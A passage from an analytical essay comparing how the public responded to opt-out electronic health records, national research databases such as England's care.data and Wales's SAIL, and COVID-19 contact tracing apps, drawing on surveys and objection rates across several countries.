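The committee noted that the 2013 review had recommended opt-out without asking the public whether it was acceptable. The health department and the agency told the committee that people who had received information and not opted out were giving explicit consent. Kean-Seng Lim, who led the doctors' association in New South Wales, disagreed. Under opt-in, his practice had spent 15 to 20 minutes with each patient explaining the record and its controls, and he saw no evidence that anything comparable was happening under opt-out.

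The agency's own tracking survey found that 16 per cent of people knew at the start of the period that they would get a record unless they opted out, and 59 per cent knew by 3 September 2018. If awareness had stopped there and only people who knew could object, the 9.9 per cent who opted out would be about one in six of those who knew they had a choice. Awareness probably kept rising, so one in six is an upper estimate. Even on that estimate, five out of six people who knew stayed in through six months of bad publicity, which is better evidence of acceptance than anything the trial produced.

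### Germany: many figures for one record

Germany obliged its public health insurers to offer an electronic patient record, the ePA, from January 2021. People had to apply for it, and two years later about 0.7 per cent of the population had done so, according to *Impulse für ein Kommunikationskonzept zum ePA-Opt-out-Verfahren* (2023), a paper from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. *Drei Viertel der Deutschen wollen elektronische Patientenakte nutzen* (2021), from the digital industry association Bitkom, reported that 76 per cent of people surveyed wanted to use the record and 0.5 per cent did. An industry association has an interest in that result, and it is easy to say yes to a pollster, but these can't explain the whole gap. Uptake under opt-in greatly understated how many people were willing to use the record.

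Several surveys also suggested that the public would tolerate a switch to opt-out. In a 2022 poll published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2023), 42 per cent of those who did not want to use the record still thought opt-out was fine. In August 2024, 61 per cent of 10,000 respondents favoured creating records automatically for people who did not object, according to a press release from the AOK-Bundesverband, a large group of public insurers (*Befragung zeigt nach wie vor viel Informationsbedarf beim Thema elektronische Patientenakte*, 2024). The BfDI, the federal data protection commissioner's office, called the change a paradigm shift, from a record that people request and manage by consent to one that the law orders.

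German insurers began creating records on 15 January 2025, and the scheme went nationwide at the end of April. A few weeks before the start, security researchers at the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, had shown that outsiders could get into other people's records. As in Australia, there was bad publicity while people were deciding whether to opt out, but in Germany far fewer than 10 per cent did.

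It is hard to establish how many people left the scheme. The usual figure, about 5 per cent, comes from a remark that the outgoing health minister, Karl Lauterbach, made to journalists the day before the national rollout, as reported in PTA IN LOVE's *ePA*, an article on a website for pharmacy staff. In November 2025 a polling firm telephoned 1,500 publicly insured adults for the data protection commissioner, and 7 per cent said they had objected. A survey that month for the national federation of consumer organisations, the vzbv's *Elektronische Patientenakte* (2026), found that 9 per cent had objected or deleted their record. That figure covers only the 94 per cent of respondents who had heard of the scheme.

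The count of actual records suggests an opt-out rate much lower than 9 per cent. The Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Elektronische Patientenakten füllen sich* reported in October 2026 that just over 73 million of the 74.5 million publicly insured people have a record. That leaves at most 1.5 million people, or about 2 per cent, without one, while 9 per cent would be 6.7 million. Sampling error is far too small to explain the difference.

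There are a few possible explanations. *Widerspruchsrechte der Versicherten bei der elektronischen Patientenakte* (2025), a leaflet from Bavaria's data protection commissioner, explains that people can keep the record and object only to particular uses of their data. Someone who has done this may well tell a pollster that they objected. A count of records created may still include those that people later deleted. People with strong views about health data are also probably more willing to answer a phone survey about it.

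The figures for active use support that last explanation. In the commissioner's survey, 12 per cent used the record actively, which meant they had downloaded their insurer's app and registered, according to the Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Elektronische Patientenakte* (2026). But when the survey came out, only about 4 million people, a little over 5 per cent of the insured, had the digital health ID that the app requires, as heise online's *Survey by Data Protection Officers* noted. The survey's share of active users therefore seems to have been more than twice the true share, and its share of objectors perhaps three times the true share. People who ignore the record altogether were presumably the hardest to reach by phone.

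The number of health IDs has since grown to about 5.1 million in April 2026, according to *Ein Jahr ePA für alle* (2026), a factsheet from gematik, the national agency for digital health, and to 5.85 million, or 8 per cent, in September, according to the Ärzteblatt. People with a health ID can open their record, but may never have done so. Dahmen, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Zum derzeitigen Stand der elektronischen Patientenakte und der digitalen Infrastruktur im Gesundheitswesen*, a set of questions from Green members of parliament to the government, asked for a better measure, the share of records that the insured person has opened at least once. Polls give higher figures. In one conducted for the pharmaceutical industry and reported by Hesse (2026) in *Bekannt, aber kaum genutzt*, 23.5 per cent of people said they used the record, but some of them may mean that their doctor does.

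Professionals use the records far more than patients do. By October 2026 doctors, pharmacies and hospitals were uploading three million documents a week and opening more than 35 million medication lists a week, up from 21 million in April. The health ministry says that more than 159,000 of the 160,000 connected institutions have worked with the record, but it can't distinguish those that opened one once as a test from those that fill it in daily. These figures don't measure whether patients accept the scheme, because most of this activity happens without patients doing anything.

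The commissioner calculated that 85 per cent of the insured want to keep their record, and 42 per cent of those not yet using it planned to start within six months. But 43 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that a record is created only after they register and install an app, and at least 11 per cent had not received the insurer's letter. People who don't know that they have a record can't have decided to keep it. Excluding these 43 per cent and the 7 per cent who objected, about half of the insured could have stayed in knowingly.

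The consumer federation's survey suggests that many people stayed in the scheme without giving it much thought. It asked the 71 per cent who did not manage their record why not, and let them give several reasons. Three quarters said they had not yet looked into it and a third saw no personal benefit, while only 13 per cent mentioned data security and the same share a lack of control over who sees what. These answers fall well short of both silent protest and consent. Among everyone surveyed, 74 per cent did not know that researchers will be able to use data from the records, the secondary use that caused most of the trouble elsewhere.

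### What happens when somebody asks

Austria and France have had opt-out records for longer. Austria's, called ELGA, began in hospitals at the end of 2015, after the doctors' chamber had campaigned against it. About 3 per cent of people have objected. France first tried an opt-in record, which opened in 2011 and had only around half a million users five years later. At the end of 2018 the public insurance fund relaunched it, still opt-in, and paid pharmacists to open records for their customers, which brought the total to nearly 10 million by 2021. In 2022 a new service, Mon espace santé, replaced it and enrolled everybody who did not object. About 2 per cent objected, and more than 65 million people now have a profile, though most have never activated it.

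| Country | Joined under opt-in | Objected under opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 49% in one region | 2.7% |
| Australia | Under 24% after six years | 1.9% in the trial, 9.9% nationally |
| France | About 15% after ten years | About 2% |
| Germany | 0.7% after two years | About 2% by the count of records, 5 to 9% by other figures |
| Austria | Never opt-in | About 3% |

Rates vary far less in the opt-out column than in the opt-in column, where uptake runs from under 1 per cent to about half. Because the opt-in schemes share the same default, the default can't fully explain a 70-fold difference in their uptake. The difference seems to depend mainly on whether anybody asked patients. Germans had to find out about the record, apply to their insurer and prove their identity, while French pharmacists and Dutch family doctors asked patients in person.

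A systematic review by Yvonne de Man and colleagues, *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data in Scientific Research* (2023), supports the same conclusion. It covers research, not patients' own care, so its figures apply only in part. Of the 15 studies it found that reported how many people consented, 13 used opt-in, and 84 per cent of the people in them agreed (60,800 of 72,418). In the one study that used only opt-out, the figure was 96.8 per cent. These researchers were mostly approaching people individually about a particular project, as Carter and colleagues observed of medical research generally. When people are asked in this way, the consent rate under opt-in gets close to the rate under opt-out.

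The last of the 15 compared the two procedures in a randomised trial in South Australia. Researchers wrote to mothers of newborn babies about linking hospital and vaccination records to check that vaccines were safe. Half the mothers had to return a form to take part, and half had to return one to refuse. Participation was 21 per cent in the first group and 96 per cent in the second. Because the groups were assigned at random, the mothers' opinions were the same on average, so for three quarters of them, taking part depended on which form they received. This is the best single measurement of the default's effect on participation in health data sharing, but it doesn't show what those three quarters wanted.

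De Man and colleagues also found that, under opt-in, people who consented were more likely to be men, and had more education and higher incomes, than those who did not. They warn that the studies organised and reported consent too differently to support general conclusions about which procedure is preferable. The skew in who consents matters for a patient record because the people most likely to benefit are often those least likely to fill in a form. This is the strongest argument for opt-out, and it does not depend on treating silence as consent.

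### A test that could tell acceptance from inertia

Germany could first test whether the effort of objecting keeps its opt-out rate low, using data its insurers already hold. Each insurer wrote its own letters to members, and the effort needed to object may well have varied too. If objection rates are much higher where objecting took two clicks than where it took a posted form, effort explains a good part of the low national figure. This would also fill a gap in the experiments that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled, which hardly varied how easy it was to opt out. However, people choose their insurer, so a difference in objection rates might reflect differences between the insurers' members.

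A proper test would have to require some people to choose, to separate those who don't object to the record from those who haven't noticed it. An insurer could draw a random sample of members who already have a record and divide it into two groups. It would leave one group alone. Everyone in the other would get a short explanation of the record, including its use in research, and would then have to choose between keeping and deleting it, with both options equally easy. About 430 people in each group would be enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 5 and 10 per cent.

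If the low opt-out rate reflects acceptance, about as many people should refuse in the second group as objected in the first. If it reflects inertia, refusals should be several times higher, perhaps 30 or 40 per cent. The commissioner's survey gives a rough idea of what the result might be. In that survey, 7 per cent had objected and 5 per cent of those not yet using the record said they still meant to, which would bring the total to about 11 per cent. That is more than five times the share of insured people who have no record, but it would still leave a large majority in favour. People may answer differently once they are told about the research use, which three quarters had not heard of.

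The insurer would also need to vary who asks. A family doctor's receptionist who asks is in effect recommending the record, and a letter from the data protection commissioner might make people suspicious. If the answers changed a great deal depending on who asked, many Germans would have no settled opinion for an opt-out rate to measure. Asking the same people the same question six months later would show how many had formed one.

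## Health data for research and planning: do safeguards win public support?

A shared patient record can at least give a patient a better-informed doctor on a night shift, but a database for research and planning offers the individual almost nothing. People therefore have more reason to ask who will see their data and why, so this is where safeguards should be most likely to win support. England tried to build such a database from family doctors' records in 2013 and again in 2021, and stopped both times. Wales and Scotland ran smaller research programmes without comparable trouble.

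### England's care.data, 2013 to 2016

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave a public body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, the power to demand identifiable records from family doctors. The centre already held hospital records for the whole country. Under care.data, which NHS England announced in 2013, the centre would collect family doctors' records every month and link them to the hospital records.

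Each extract would include the patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender, which the Centre needed to match the two sets of records (Sterckx, Rakic and colleagues, 2015, *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection*). It would also include coded diagnoses, referrals, prescriptions, vaccinations and measurements such as blood pressure. According to Presser, Hruskova and colleagues, in *Care.data and access to UK health records*, it would leave out doctors' free-text notes and some sensitive subjects, such as HIV, abortion and IVF. Outside analysts would normally receive a version with a pseudonym in place of the identifiers. The Centre acknowledged a small risk that someone could still identify a patient.

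In August 2013 a letter gave family doctors eight weeks to tell their patients about care.data. The doctors replied that they had neither the time nor the money, so NHS England took over the publicity and in January 2014 posted a leaflet to 26.5 million homes. An independent panel had advised that the leaflet was not fit for purpose, but by then it had gone to the printers. The leaflet described the benefits of sharing but not the risks, barely mentioned care.data by name, and contained no opt-out form. It wasn't addressed to anyone, and some households found it among takeaway menus. In a BBC poll the following month, 29 per cent of 860 adults remembered receiving it.

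The opt-out was weaker than it looked. Patients could stop their record from leaving the surgery (a "Type 1" objection) or stop the Information Centre from passing on identifiable data about them (a "Type 2" objection). The health secretary had promised to respect both, but no statute guaranteed either, and the data protection regulator said it could not enforce them. Under NHS England's original design, anyone who had not opted out by the launch could not withdraw later. A year after the leaflet, the Centre told parliament that it had mishandled the Type 2 code and that people would have to register their choice again. NHS England's *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) stated that the opt-out was not yet in operation.

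In February 2014 the public learned that the Information Centre's predecessor had released hospital data to an actuarial body, and many people took this to mean that insurers could read their medical records. NHS England paused care.data on 18 February. Partridge (2014), in *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre*, counted 3,059 releases of potentially identifiable data between 2005 and 2013. Universities received 879 of them and private companies 588, and in two cases nobody could identify the recipient. Three reinsurance companies still had the right to use data they had received. The auditors found poor records, unclear decisions and nine research projects that had been receiving data on deaths without the proper approval, but no evidence of wrongdoing by staff. No patient had ever complained of a breach.

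Parliament responded quickly with a law that, from May 2014, allowed releases only for health care, adult social care or the promotion of health, which seemed to exclude life insurers but not drug companies. NHS England also planned to test its communications in four areas with about two million patients before a national launch. That launch still had not happened when the government commissioned another review from Fiona Caldicott, who, as National Data Guardian, was the official adviser on patient confidentiality. Her *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* (2016) concluded that even experts struggled with the rules on using data beyond a patient's own care, so patients could hardly have consented to them. It proposed a single, simpler opt-out. The NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, the ministerial statement published the same day, closed care.data, which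 had never collected any records from family doctors, on the grounds that the new model went further.

We therefore can't know whether patients would have accepted the improved version, but the doctors' reaction gives some indication. Two months after the law changed, the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, voted that care.data should not continue in its present form and should become opt-in. In August 2014 the trade magazine *Pulse* surveyed more than 400 family doctors, and 31 per cent said they would opt their patients out if NHS England refused to make the scheme opt-in, even though doing so was unlawful. Angry doctors were probably more likely to reply, but a real legal safeguard had clearly not ended doctors' opposition.

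### Three reasons for the failure

Carter and colleagues give three reasons why care.data lacked a social licence. First, it offered poor "warrants of trust", the signs by which people judge that somebody responsible is in charge. Examples were the junk-mail leaflet and the lack of extra time or money for doctors to talk to patients who were unsure, even vulnerable groups such as care home residents. Second, it disrupted what people expected of their family doctor, who had always kept their confidences but would now send them to a national body every month. Third, people could not be sure that it was a public good. Five of its six aims concerned choice, quality and accountability in health care, but the sixth was to drive economic growth by attracting research to England.

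These explanations call for different remedies. Better letters and visible oversight might have repaired the warrants of trust, but they would have done little for patients who thought their records should stay in the surgery, and nothing for those who objected to drug companies profiting from the data. Only the first explanation concerns safeguards in the ordinary sense, although limits on who may buy data would help with the third.

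Sterckx and colleagues provide some evidence of what patients thought. They read all 201 comments on NHS England's care.data website and the readers' comments on two *Guardian* articles. They sorted the objections into seven kinds, including lack of transparency, erosion of trust in doctors and commercialisation, which gives some support to all three diagnoses. They also found objections that Carter and colleagues do not emphasise, such as the view that the data were the patient's property. But the commenters were self-selected, and the researchers did not count how often each objection appeared, so the study can't show which mattered most.

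Research for the Caldicott review, which included eight focus groups and a survey of over 400 patients and service users, found that public views on data sharing had changed little since 2013, before the leaflet. People still mostly supported using their data to run the health service when somebody explained the benefits, and some were still suspicious of commercial companies. If that is right, the uproar was more about care.data itself than about a general collapse of trust or new hostility to research.

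### Wales and Scotland: accepted or unnoticed?

The Welsh databank, SAIL, is based at Swansea University. The Information Centre could demand records, whereas SAIL relies on hospitals and family doctors to supply them voluntarily (Mourby, Doidge and colleagues, 2019, *Health Data Linkage for UK Public Interest Research*). A provider splits its data in two before sending anything. The names and addresses go to a Welsh NHS body, which replaces them with a code. The clinical details go to Swansea, where staff use the code to link a person's records without learning who they are.

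Researchers never receive a copy of the database. They apply to a review panel that includes the BMA, Public Health Wales and members of the public. According to *Data Safe Havens and Trust*, approved researchers must have completed training and signed an agreement. They see only the data their project needs, through a secure gateway, and staff check any results before they can be taken out. In one study, researchers linked health records to a scheme that gave poorer households new boilers and insulation. The following winter, breathing problems recorded by family doctors fell by 3.9 per cent in the 16,353 households that had received the work, and rose by 9.8 per cent among those still waiting. The study's initial report called for further analysis, but such a result is much easier to explain to a patient than "economic growth".

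The Scottish Health Informatics Programme (SHIP), a research programme that ran from 2009 to 2013, developed ways of linking health records with each other and with other public data. Public bodies kept their own data, and the people responsible for that data chose between consent, anonymisation and formal authorisation according to each project's risk. SHIP involved no new law and no English-style national extract of records from every surgery. It began consulting the public before the system was complete. *Moving from trust to trustworthiness* (Aitken, Cunningham-Burley and Pagliari, 2016) describes eight focus groups with 50 people in 2010 and 2011, and a workshop for 28 researchers, data managers and lay representatives.

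| | care.data | SAIL | SHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it obtained data | Legal demand | Voluntary supply | Existing holders agreed to link |
| Who held the data | A national agency | A university, without names | The existing holders |
| Access for outsiders | Copies under contract | Secure gateway, results checked | Controls matched to each project's risk |
| Public involvement | Leaflet after the design was settled | Public members on the review panel | Focus groups during the design |

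SHIP's managers disagreed about what the focus groups were for. Some hoped that telling people more would make them trust the programme, while others wanted to find out what people disliked and change it. The groups paid most attention to motives. Participants who believed that researchers worked in the public interest tended to support SHIP, and those who doubted it did not. The team recruited through support groups, a youth centre and circles of acquaintances, so the study doesn't show how common either view was in Scotland, but it suggests that people judged the safeguards by what they thought of the people operating them.

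Neither programme faced the public attention that comes with sending a leaflet to every home. *Public responses to the sharing and linkage of health data for research*, a systematic review from 2016, found wide but conditional support for such research, though few people knew it was already happening. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Emergency Department–Based Violence Intervention Programs*, a protocol for a study using SAIL, notes that the databank holds anonymised records without asking for individual consent. A Welsh patient who has never heard of SAIL has not meaningfully accepted it. England has also had little-publicised schemes, such as the QResearch database, but Laurie and colleagues point out that telling people similar uses already existed on a smaller scale did not help care.data.

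Newspapers and broadcasters in Wales and Scotland covered the care.data scandal, so people there had reason in 2014 to ask what was happening to their own records. SAIL survived and was still approving projects in 2026. Its design probably helped, because a journalist checking whether a reinsurer had obtained Welsh records would have found that SAIL did not hand out copies. This counts in favour of Wales and Scotland, but it does not establish public support.

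### The second attempt

On 12 May 2021 NHS Digital, the renamed Information Centre, launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research, which would again collect coded records from every practice in England. Patients had until 23 June to object. The scheme's safeguards were better than care.data's in 2013. Software would replace identifying details with codes before the data left the surgery, the 2014 law limited releases, and patients could now register an objection to secondary use online.

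Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs in the month to the end of June. This was about twelve times the May figure of about 107,000 given by Kelly in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*, and the rise came once the campaign against the scheme took off. The government moved the start to September and then postponed it indefinitely. It promised that patients could have their data deleted and that researchers would work inside a secure environment instead of receiving copies.

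| Date | Share of patients in England who had objected |
|---|---|
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% |
| 1 November 2021 | 5.39% |
| January 2024 | 5.40% |
| November 2024 | 5.40% |
| End of May 2026 | 5.62% |

The starting figure was already high because of care.data. *Using routinely recorded data in the UK to assess outcomes* reports that the scheme left more than 1.2 million Type 2 objections, or 2.2 per cent of the population. Although safeguards were better in 2021, there were more objections in one month than over the whole life of care.data. The comparison is not entirely fair, because objecting took a few minutes online in 2021, whereas in 2014 people had to speak to their doctor. People who had lived through care.data had also learned what to look for. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public was waiting for stronger legal and technical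 protection.

If people had objected because the terms were bad, some should have withdrawn their objections after the government promised better ones, but the rate has hardly moved in the years since. This doesn't show that people rejected the new terms, because the default keeps objectors out just as it keeps everyone else in. An objection stands until the person withdraws it, and NHS England keeps it on file even after they die. Most objectors probably never heard about the promises.

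The published opt-out rate also depends partly on doctors. Tazare and colleagues cite an analysis of 2017 data suggesting that a few practices had opted patients out by default. That may explain some of the gap between Doncaster, where 2.31 per cent of patients were opted out at the end of June 2021, and Oldham, where 11.35 per cent were. The rise in June 2021 looks more like individual choice. It was steepest among people in their forties, whose rate more than doubled to 6.04 per cent, and had no clear link to how deprived an area was.

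Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a survey of 1,279 adults in May 2026, in which 27 per cent thought they had opted out. Most of them must have been mistaken, since the official figure is 5.62 per cent, even though that figure covers England and the survey covered the whole UK. Oddly, 64 per cent of those who thought they had opted out were confident that the NHS protects data well, against 52 per cent of everyone surveyed. Believing that they have a way out may make people feel safer. If so, the right to object is itself a safeguard that wins support, even among people who haven't used it.

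That right can weaken research. Tazare and colleagues calculate that if 5 per cent of ten million adults opted out at random, a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the rate of a rare cancer would have a 78 per cent chance. Bias is a bigger worry than this small loss. Suppose that anxiety and a rare cancer are unrelated, that 5 per cent of people with neither condition opt out, and that 20 per cent of people with either or both do. Among those who remain, the odds of having the cancer will appear about 19 per cent higher in people with anxiety (0.95 ÷ 0.80), despite there being no link. Researchers couldn't correct for this because they would have no data on the people who opted out. medConfidential (2026), a campaign group that privacy activists founded to oppose care.data, says the best evidence shows that opt-outs have no material effect. Tazare and colleagues concede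 that one large research database was still broadly representative in May 2021. Researchers can't settle the matter with the data available to them, but an opt-out rate of 5 per cent probably does little harm to most studies.

### Family doctors as gatekeepers

Family doctors affected both English schemes because each practice is legally the "controller" of its patients' records, so it decides who may have them and answers for the consequences. In 2013 this left doctors with two conflicting duties. The 2012 Act obliged them to hand over the data, and data protection law obliged them to tell patients first. They feared that they could be sued if they complied and would break the law if they didn't.

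Patients also ask their doctors about the scheme. A doctor in Lancashire told *Pulse* that patients were willing at first, because they assumed the scheme would help emergency doctors treat them, but withdrew after learning that drug researchers could use their records. He was explaining the scheme accurately, as a safeguard is supposed to require. In January 2014 another survey of 400 family doctors found that 41 per cent meant to opt out themselves, and it is hard to see how they could have reassured their patients.

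If the veto-point explanation is right, governments will try to bypass doctors, and this has begun to happen. According to a separate note from medConfidential, a 2026 legal direction makes practices supply coded records despite their objections. The group's description of the direction as a blank cheque for the health secretary is contestable, because the title describes it as covering research to which people have consented. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), an essay by a trainee family doctor, argues that the single patient record proposed in that year's Health Bill would move control from clinicians to politicians. Even if doctors lost their formal power, patients could still ask them for advice.

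### Finland, Denmark and the European regulation

Finland is the clearest example of a country putting safeguards in place before a controversy. A 2019 law created Findata, a single authority that issues permits for secondary use of health and social data. Previously, a researcher who needed hospital records, prescriptions and benefit payments had to apply to each holder separately. Findata assesses one application, gathers and links the data, removes the identifiers and makes the result available in a secure computing environment. The law added no simple opt-out, so people have to rely on the general right to object under EU data protection law.

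Findata has lasted, even though in its first year a blackmailer began publishing therapy notes stolen from Vastaamo, a private psychotherapy company. Findata had no part in the breach. The loudest complaints about Findata have come from researchers, who dislike its fees and delays. Finns may have accepted it because it is careful, because they trust the state, or because few people outside research have heard of it.

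Denmark helps separate the first two possibilities. Danes also trust their authorities, and for decades they have let researchers use national registers without individual consent. The Danish General Practice Database, DAMD, began as a tool to help family doctors monitor patients with a few chronic diseases. A 2011 agreement made the software compulsory for practices, and it came to collect diagnosis codes for almost everything. In 2014 a family doctor and the press drew attention to this, and the authorities concluded that most of the collection had no legal basis. Collection stopped, but the National Archives wanted to preserve the data. This caused another row, and in 2015 the authorities had the database deleted.

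Denmark and Finland had very similar levels of prior trust, so trust cannot explain the difference in outcome. Legal limits can, because DAMD had expanded beyond what it was permitted to do, while Findata works within a law written for the purpose. This is the best evidence for the safeguards explanation among these cases, but the schemes also got their data from different places. DAMD took data directly from doctors' consultations, as care.data would have done, whereas Findata mostly uses registers that the state already held. DAMD also ended because of an official finding of illegality, which doctors had pressed for, rather than mass objections by patients.

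The European Union has written much of the Finnish model into law. Under the European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, every member state must appoint a body to issue permits, and researchers must work in secure environments. People can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse that choice. A member state may override an opt-out for certain important public purposes if it passes a law with its own protections. The regulation applies generally from March 2027, but its rules on secondary use apply to most kinds of data from March 2029 and to the rest, including genetic data, from March 2031.

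### Whom do safeguards reassure?

A sceptic could argue, with good reason, that these safeguards reassure lawyers, ethicists and officials but that the public never looks at them. The rules baffled the experts Caldicott consulted, SHIP's focus groups cared more about motives than procedures, and England's second scheme met more objections than its first despite having better protections. This fits Carter and colleagues' account, in which people respond to cues.

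But the public takes some of its cues from experts. Patients hear about a scheme from their doctor, a charity or a journalist who has asked a specialist, and if those people are worried, the public soon will be too. Safeguards also determine how much there is for a journalist to expose. A stricter limit on recipients would have kept the reinsurers from getting the hospital data, and DAMD's critics would have had much less to expose if the database had covered only its original diseases. This fits Schmidt and Wood's view that good procedure mainly prevents a loss of legitimacy. It also suggests that limits on purpose and recipients do more to protect public support than better encryption, since neither scandal involved hacking.

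After care.data, Tjeerd-Pieter van Staa and colleagues blamed both its flawed implementation and earlier mismanagement of data for making privacy a mainstream concern. If they are right, safeguards need years of uneventful operation before they win support, and a test a few weeks after launch will underestimate their effect. The English health service could still write to a random sample of the more than three million people who have objected, telling half only how to change their choice and the other half also about the secure environment, the legal limits and the right to deletion. Withdrawn objections in the first group would measure inertia, and any extra withdrawals in the second would measure how much the safeguards matter to people who know about them. A third letter naming the organisations that may use the data would show whether the recipient matters more. This is plausible because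 in 2026 a health minister blamed mistrust of the American contractor Palantir for about 60,000 new opt-outs, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*.

The European regulation will allow a larger but messier comparison. From 2029 its member states will have similar permit bodies and the same basic right to object, but very different levels of trust and histories with family doctors' data. If safeguards decide whether people accept data sharing, objection rates should be low and fairly similar across countries, even where most people have heard of the scheme. If rates vary widely despite the common rules, that would suggest that trust, the doctors or the recipients matter more. Governments would have to publish surveys of awareness alongside the objection counts, because a low rate in a country where nobody has heard of the right to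 object would be no more informative than the silence about SAIL.

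## Contact tracing apps: privacy design or trust in government?

Contact tracing apps already allow the kind of comparison between countries that Europe's health data rules will make possible from 2029. Simko, Chang and colleagues (2020) reported in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy* that 46 countries outside the United States were using one by mid-November 2020. The apps did nearly the same job and came out within months of one another.

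Public debate about contact tracing apps centred on privacy. Many engineers and campaigners assumed that people would install an app if it kept their contacts off government servers. If uptake depends instead on people's existing trust in government, the design should make little difference, and countries with more trust should generally have higher uptake.

### Matching on a server and matching on the phone

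Suppose Anna and Ben, who are strangers, sit near each other on a bus for half an hour with the app running. Each phone stores the other's code, the time and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. These records stay on the phones. Two days later Anna tests positive, and the health service gives her a one-time password so that pranksters can't report false infections.

If a central server does the matching, it gives Ben's phone its codes when he signs up and can trace them back to him. After Anna's phone uploads the codes it received on the bus, the server uses the time and signal strength to estimate how risky each encounter was, and warns Ben or passes his details to a human contact tracer. The authority now has a list of people Anna has been near. Epidemiologists can use such lists to find clusters and adjust the warnings, and other officials may find uses for them too.

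If the matching happens on the phone, Anna's phone creates a new secret key every day and generates its own codes from it. After her test, it uploads only those keys. Ben's phone downloads them, recreates the codes, finds the match, scores the risk and shows him a warning. The authority doesn't know that he was on the bus, so nobody can ring him to check that he is staying at home or count how many people Anna exposed.

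In May 2020, Apple and Google released a system that checks on the phone itself whether a user has been near someone infected, and most European governments adopted it. Whether the matching happens on the phone or on a central server, someone who met only one person on the day of the contact can work out from a warning who was ill.

### Three quarters said yes

*Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Altmann et al., 2020) surveyed 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States in March and April 2020, before any of these countries had an app. Respondents read a description of an app that would warn them if they had spent 15 minutes near an infected person. The description did not mention where the matching would happen. In the opt-in version, 74.8 per cent said they would definitely or probably download the app. In the opt-out version,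 phone companies would install it on every phone, and 67.7 per cent said they would keep it.

Distrust of government was one of the main barriers to adoption. About 42 per cent of respondents worried that the government would use the app for surveillance after the epidemic, and 35 per cent that it would expose their phone to hackers. After controlling for age, country, health and other factors, people who trusted their government completely were 25.9 percentage points more likely to say they would install the app than people who didn't trust it at all. The link with trust was stronger for the opt-out version, which fits the earlier evidence that defaults have less effect when people distrust whoever set them.

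No government in the survey was able to try the opt-out version, because only Apple and Google could have switched matching on by default, and they chose opt-in. Experience with opt-out health records suggests that most people would not have turned the app off. Masel, Petrie and colleagues (2023), in *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2*, point out that Apple's service for finding lost devices uses Bluetooth in a similar way and is on unless the owner turns it off.

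Actual uptake was far lower than the survey suggested. According to Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation, downloads in November 2020 equalled 40.2 per cent of the population in Ireland, 28.3 per cent in the UK and 26.3 per cent in Germany, the three highest rates in its comparison. The average across the 11 European countries with data was 16.6 per cent.

Downloads also overstate use. *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app* (Dowthwaite, Wagner and colleagues) reports that by February 2021 downloads of the English and Welsh app were equivalent to 56 per cent of British smartphone owners over 16, but only 28 per cent of people had actively used it in the period before the paper's survey in late 2020.

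Some of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from the survey itself. Only 6,166 of the 10,308 people who agreed to take part passed a comprehension check and went on to the main questions, so the answers come from people who read carefully. They also answered in the first weeks of lockdown, when they had no reason yet to think the app would fail.

French and Italian respondents were more willing than Germans to use an app. But in a comparison for 2020 that Euronews (2021) reported, 21.7 per cent of Germans were using their app, against 16.2 per cent of Italians and 3.3 per cent of the French. Trust helped to predict which individuals said yes, but stated willingness did not predict which countries would have higher use.

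### What people chose when the app varied

*Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021) compared attitudes to imaginary apps with what people did about a real one, using a survey of 4,357 people in Germany in four waves between March and November 2020. In the first two waves, each respondent judged one of several imaginary tracking schemes. Between 61 and 64 per cent accepted a mild scheme, 59 per cent a Bluetooth one, and 55 to 56 per cent a severe one that the researchers call nearly oppressive. Respondents understood that the severe scheme was much worse for their privacy, yet accepted it almost as often.

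Germany's actual app, the Corona-Warn-App, launched in June and matched contacts on the phone. In the later survey waves, 36 and 41 per cent of respondents said they had downloaded it. The best predictors of downloading were trust in the app's security and belief that it worked. Trust in science and in government guidelines predicted both moderately well, so general trust may affect uptake indirectly. But installing the app may also have led people to think better of it, and a survey taken afterwards can't show which came first.

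By November only 26 per cent of people without the app knew that it used Bluetooth. A careful design can't reassure people who don't know how the app works unless someone they trust tells them about it.

Timing also mattered, because a government that launched its app in the autumn faced a warier public. In March, 68 per cent of respondents would have let the government see people's medical records to fight the virus. By November, with infections rising again, the share had fallen to 35 per cent.

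People had some reason to doubt that the apps worked. The European Data Journalism Network's *EU Track and Trace* counted 1.82 million infections reported through apps in the EU up to November 2021, about 5 per cent of confirmed cases. The English and Welsh app did better, and by one estimate it cut the second wave there by a quarter.

*Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* (Horvath, Banducci and James, 2020), a British study, examined whether people care who runs the app. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented products whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature matters. In May 2020, 1,504 people each made five choices between two apps. The apps differed in where the data went, who held them, how long they were kept, and how much detail about contacts and places the phone uploaded. If people had no preference, each kind of app would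 win half its comparisons.

| App | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Central server run by the NHS | 55.94% |
| Matching on the phone | 47.63% |
| Central server run by the government | 45.85% |

Respondents preferred the NHS version even though the researchers sometimes gave it more intrusive features. Reading about data breaches beforehand did not change which system they preferred. Changing the operator of a central server from the government to the NHS raised support by ten points, while replacing the government's server with matching on the phone raised it by less than two. The same people judged both operators at the same time, so their general trust in the state can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that acceptance depends on who operates the system, though the study measured only stated choices.

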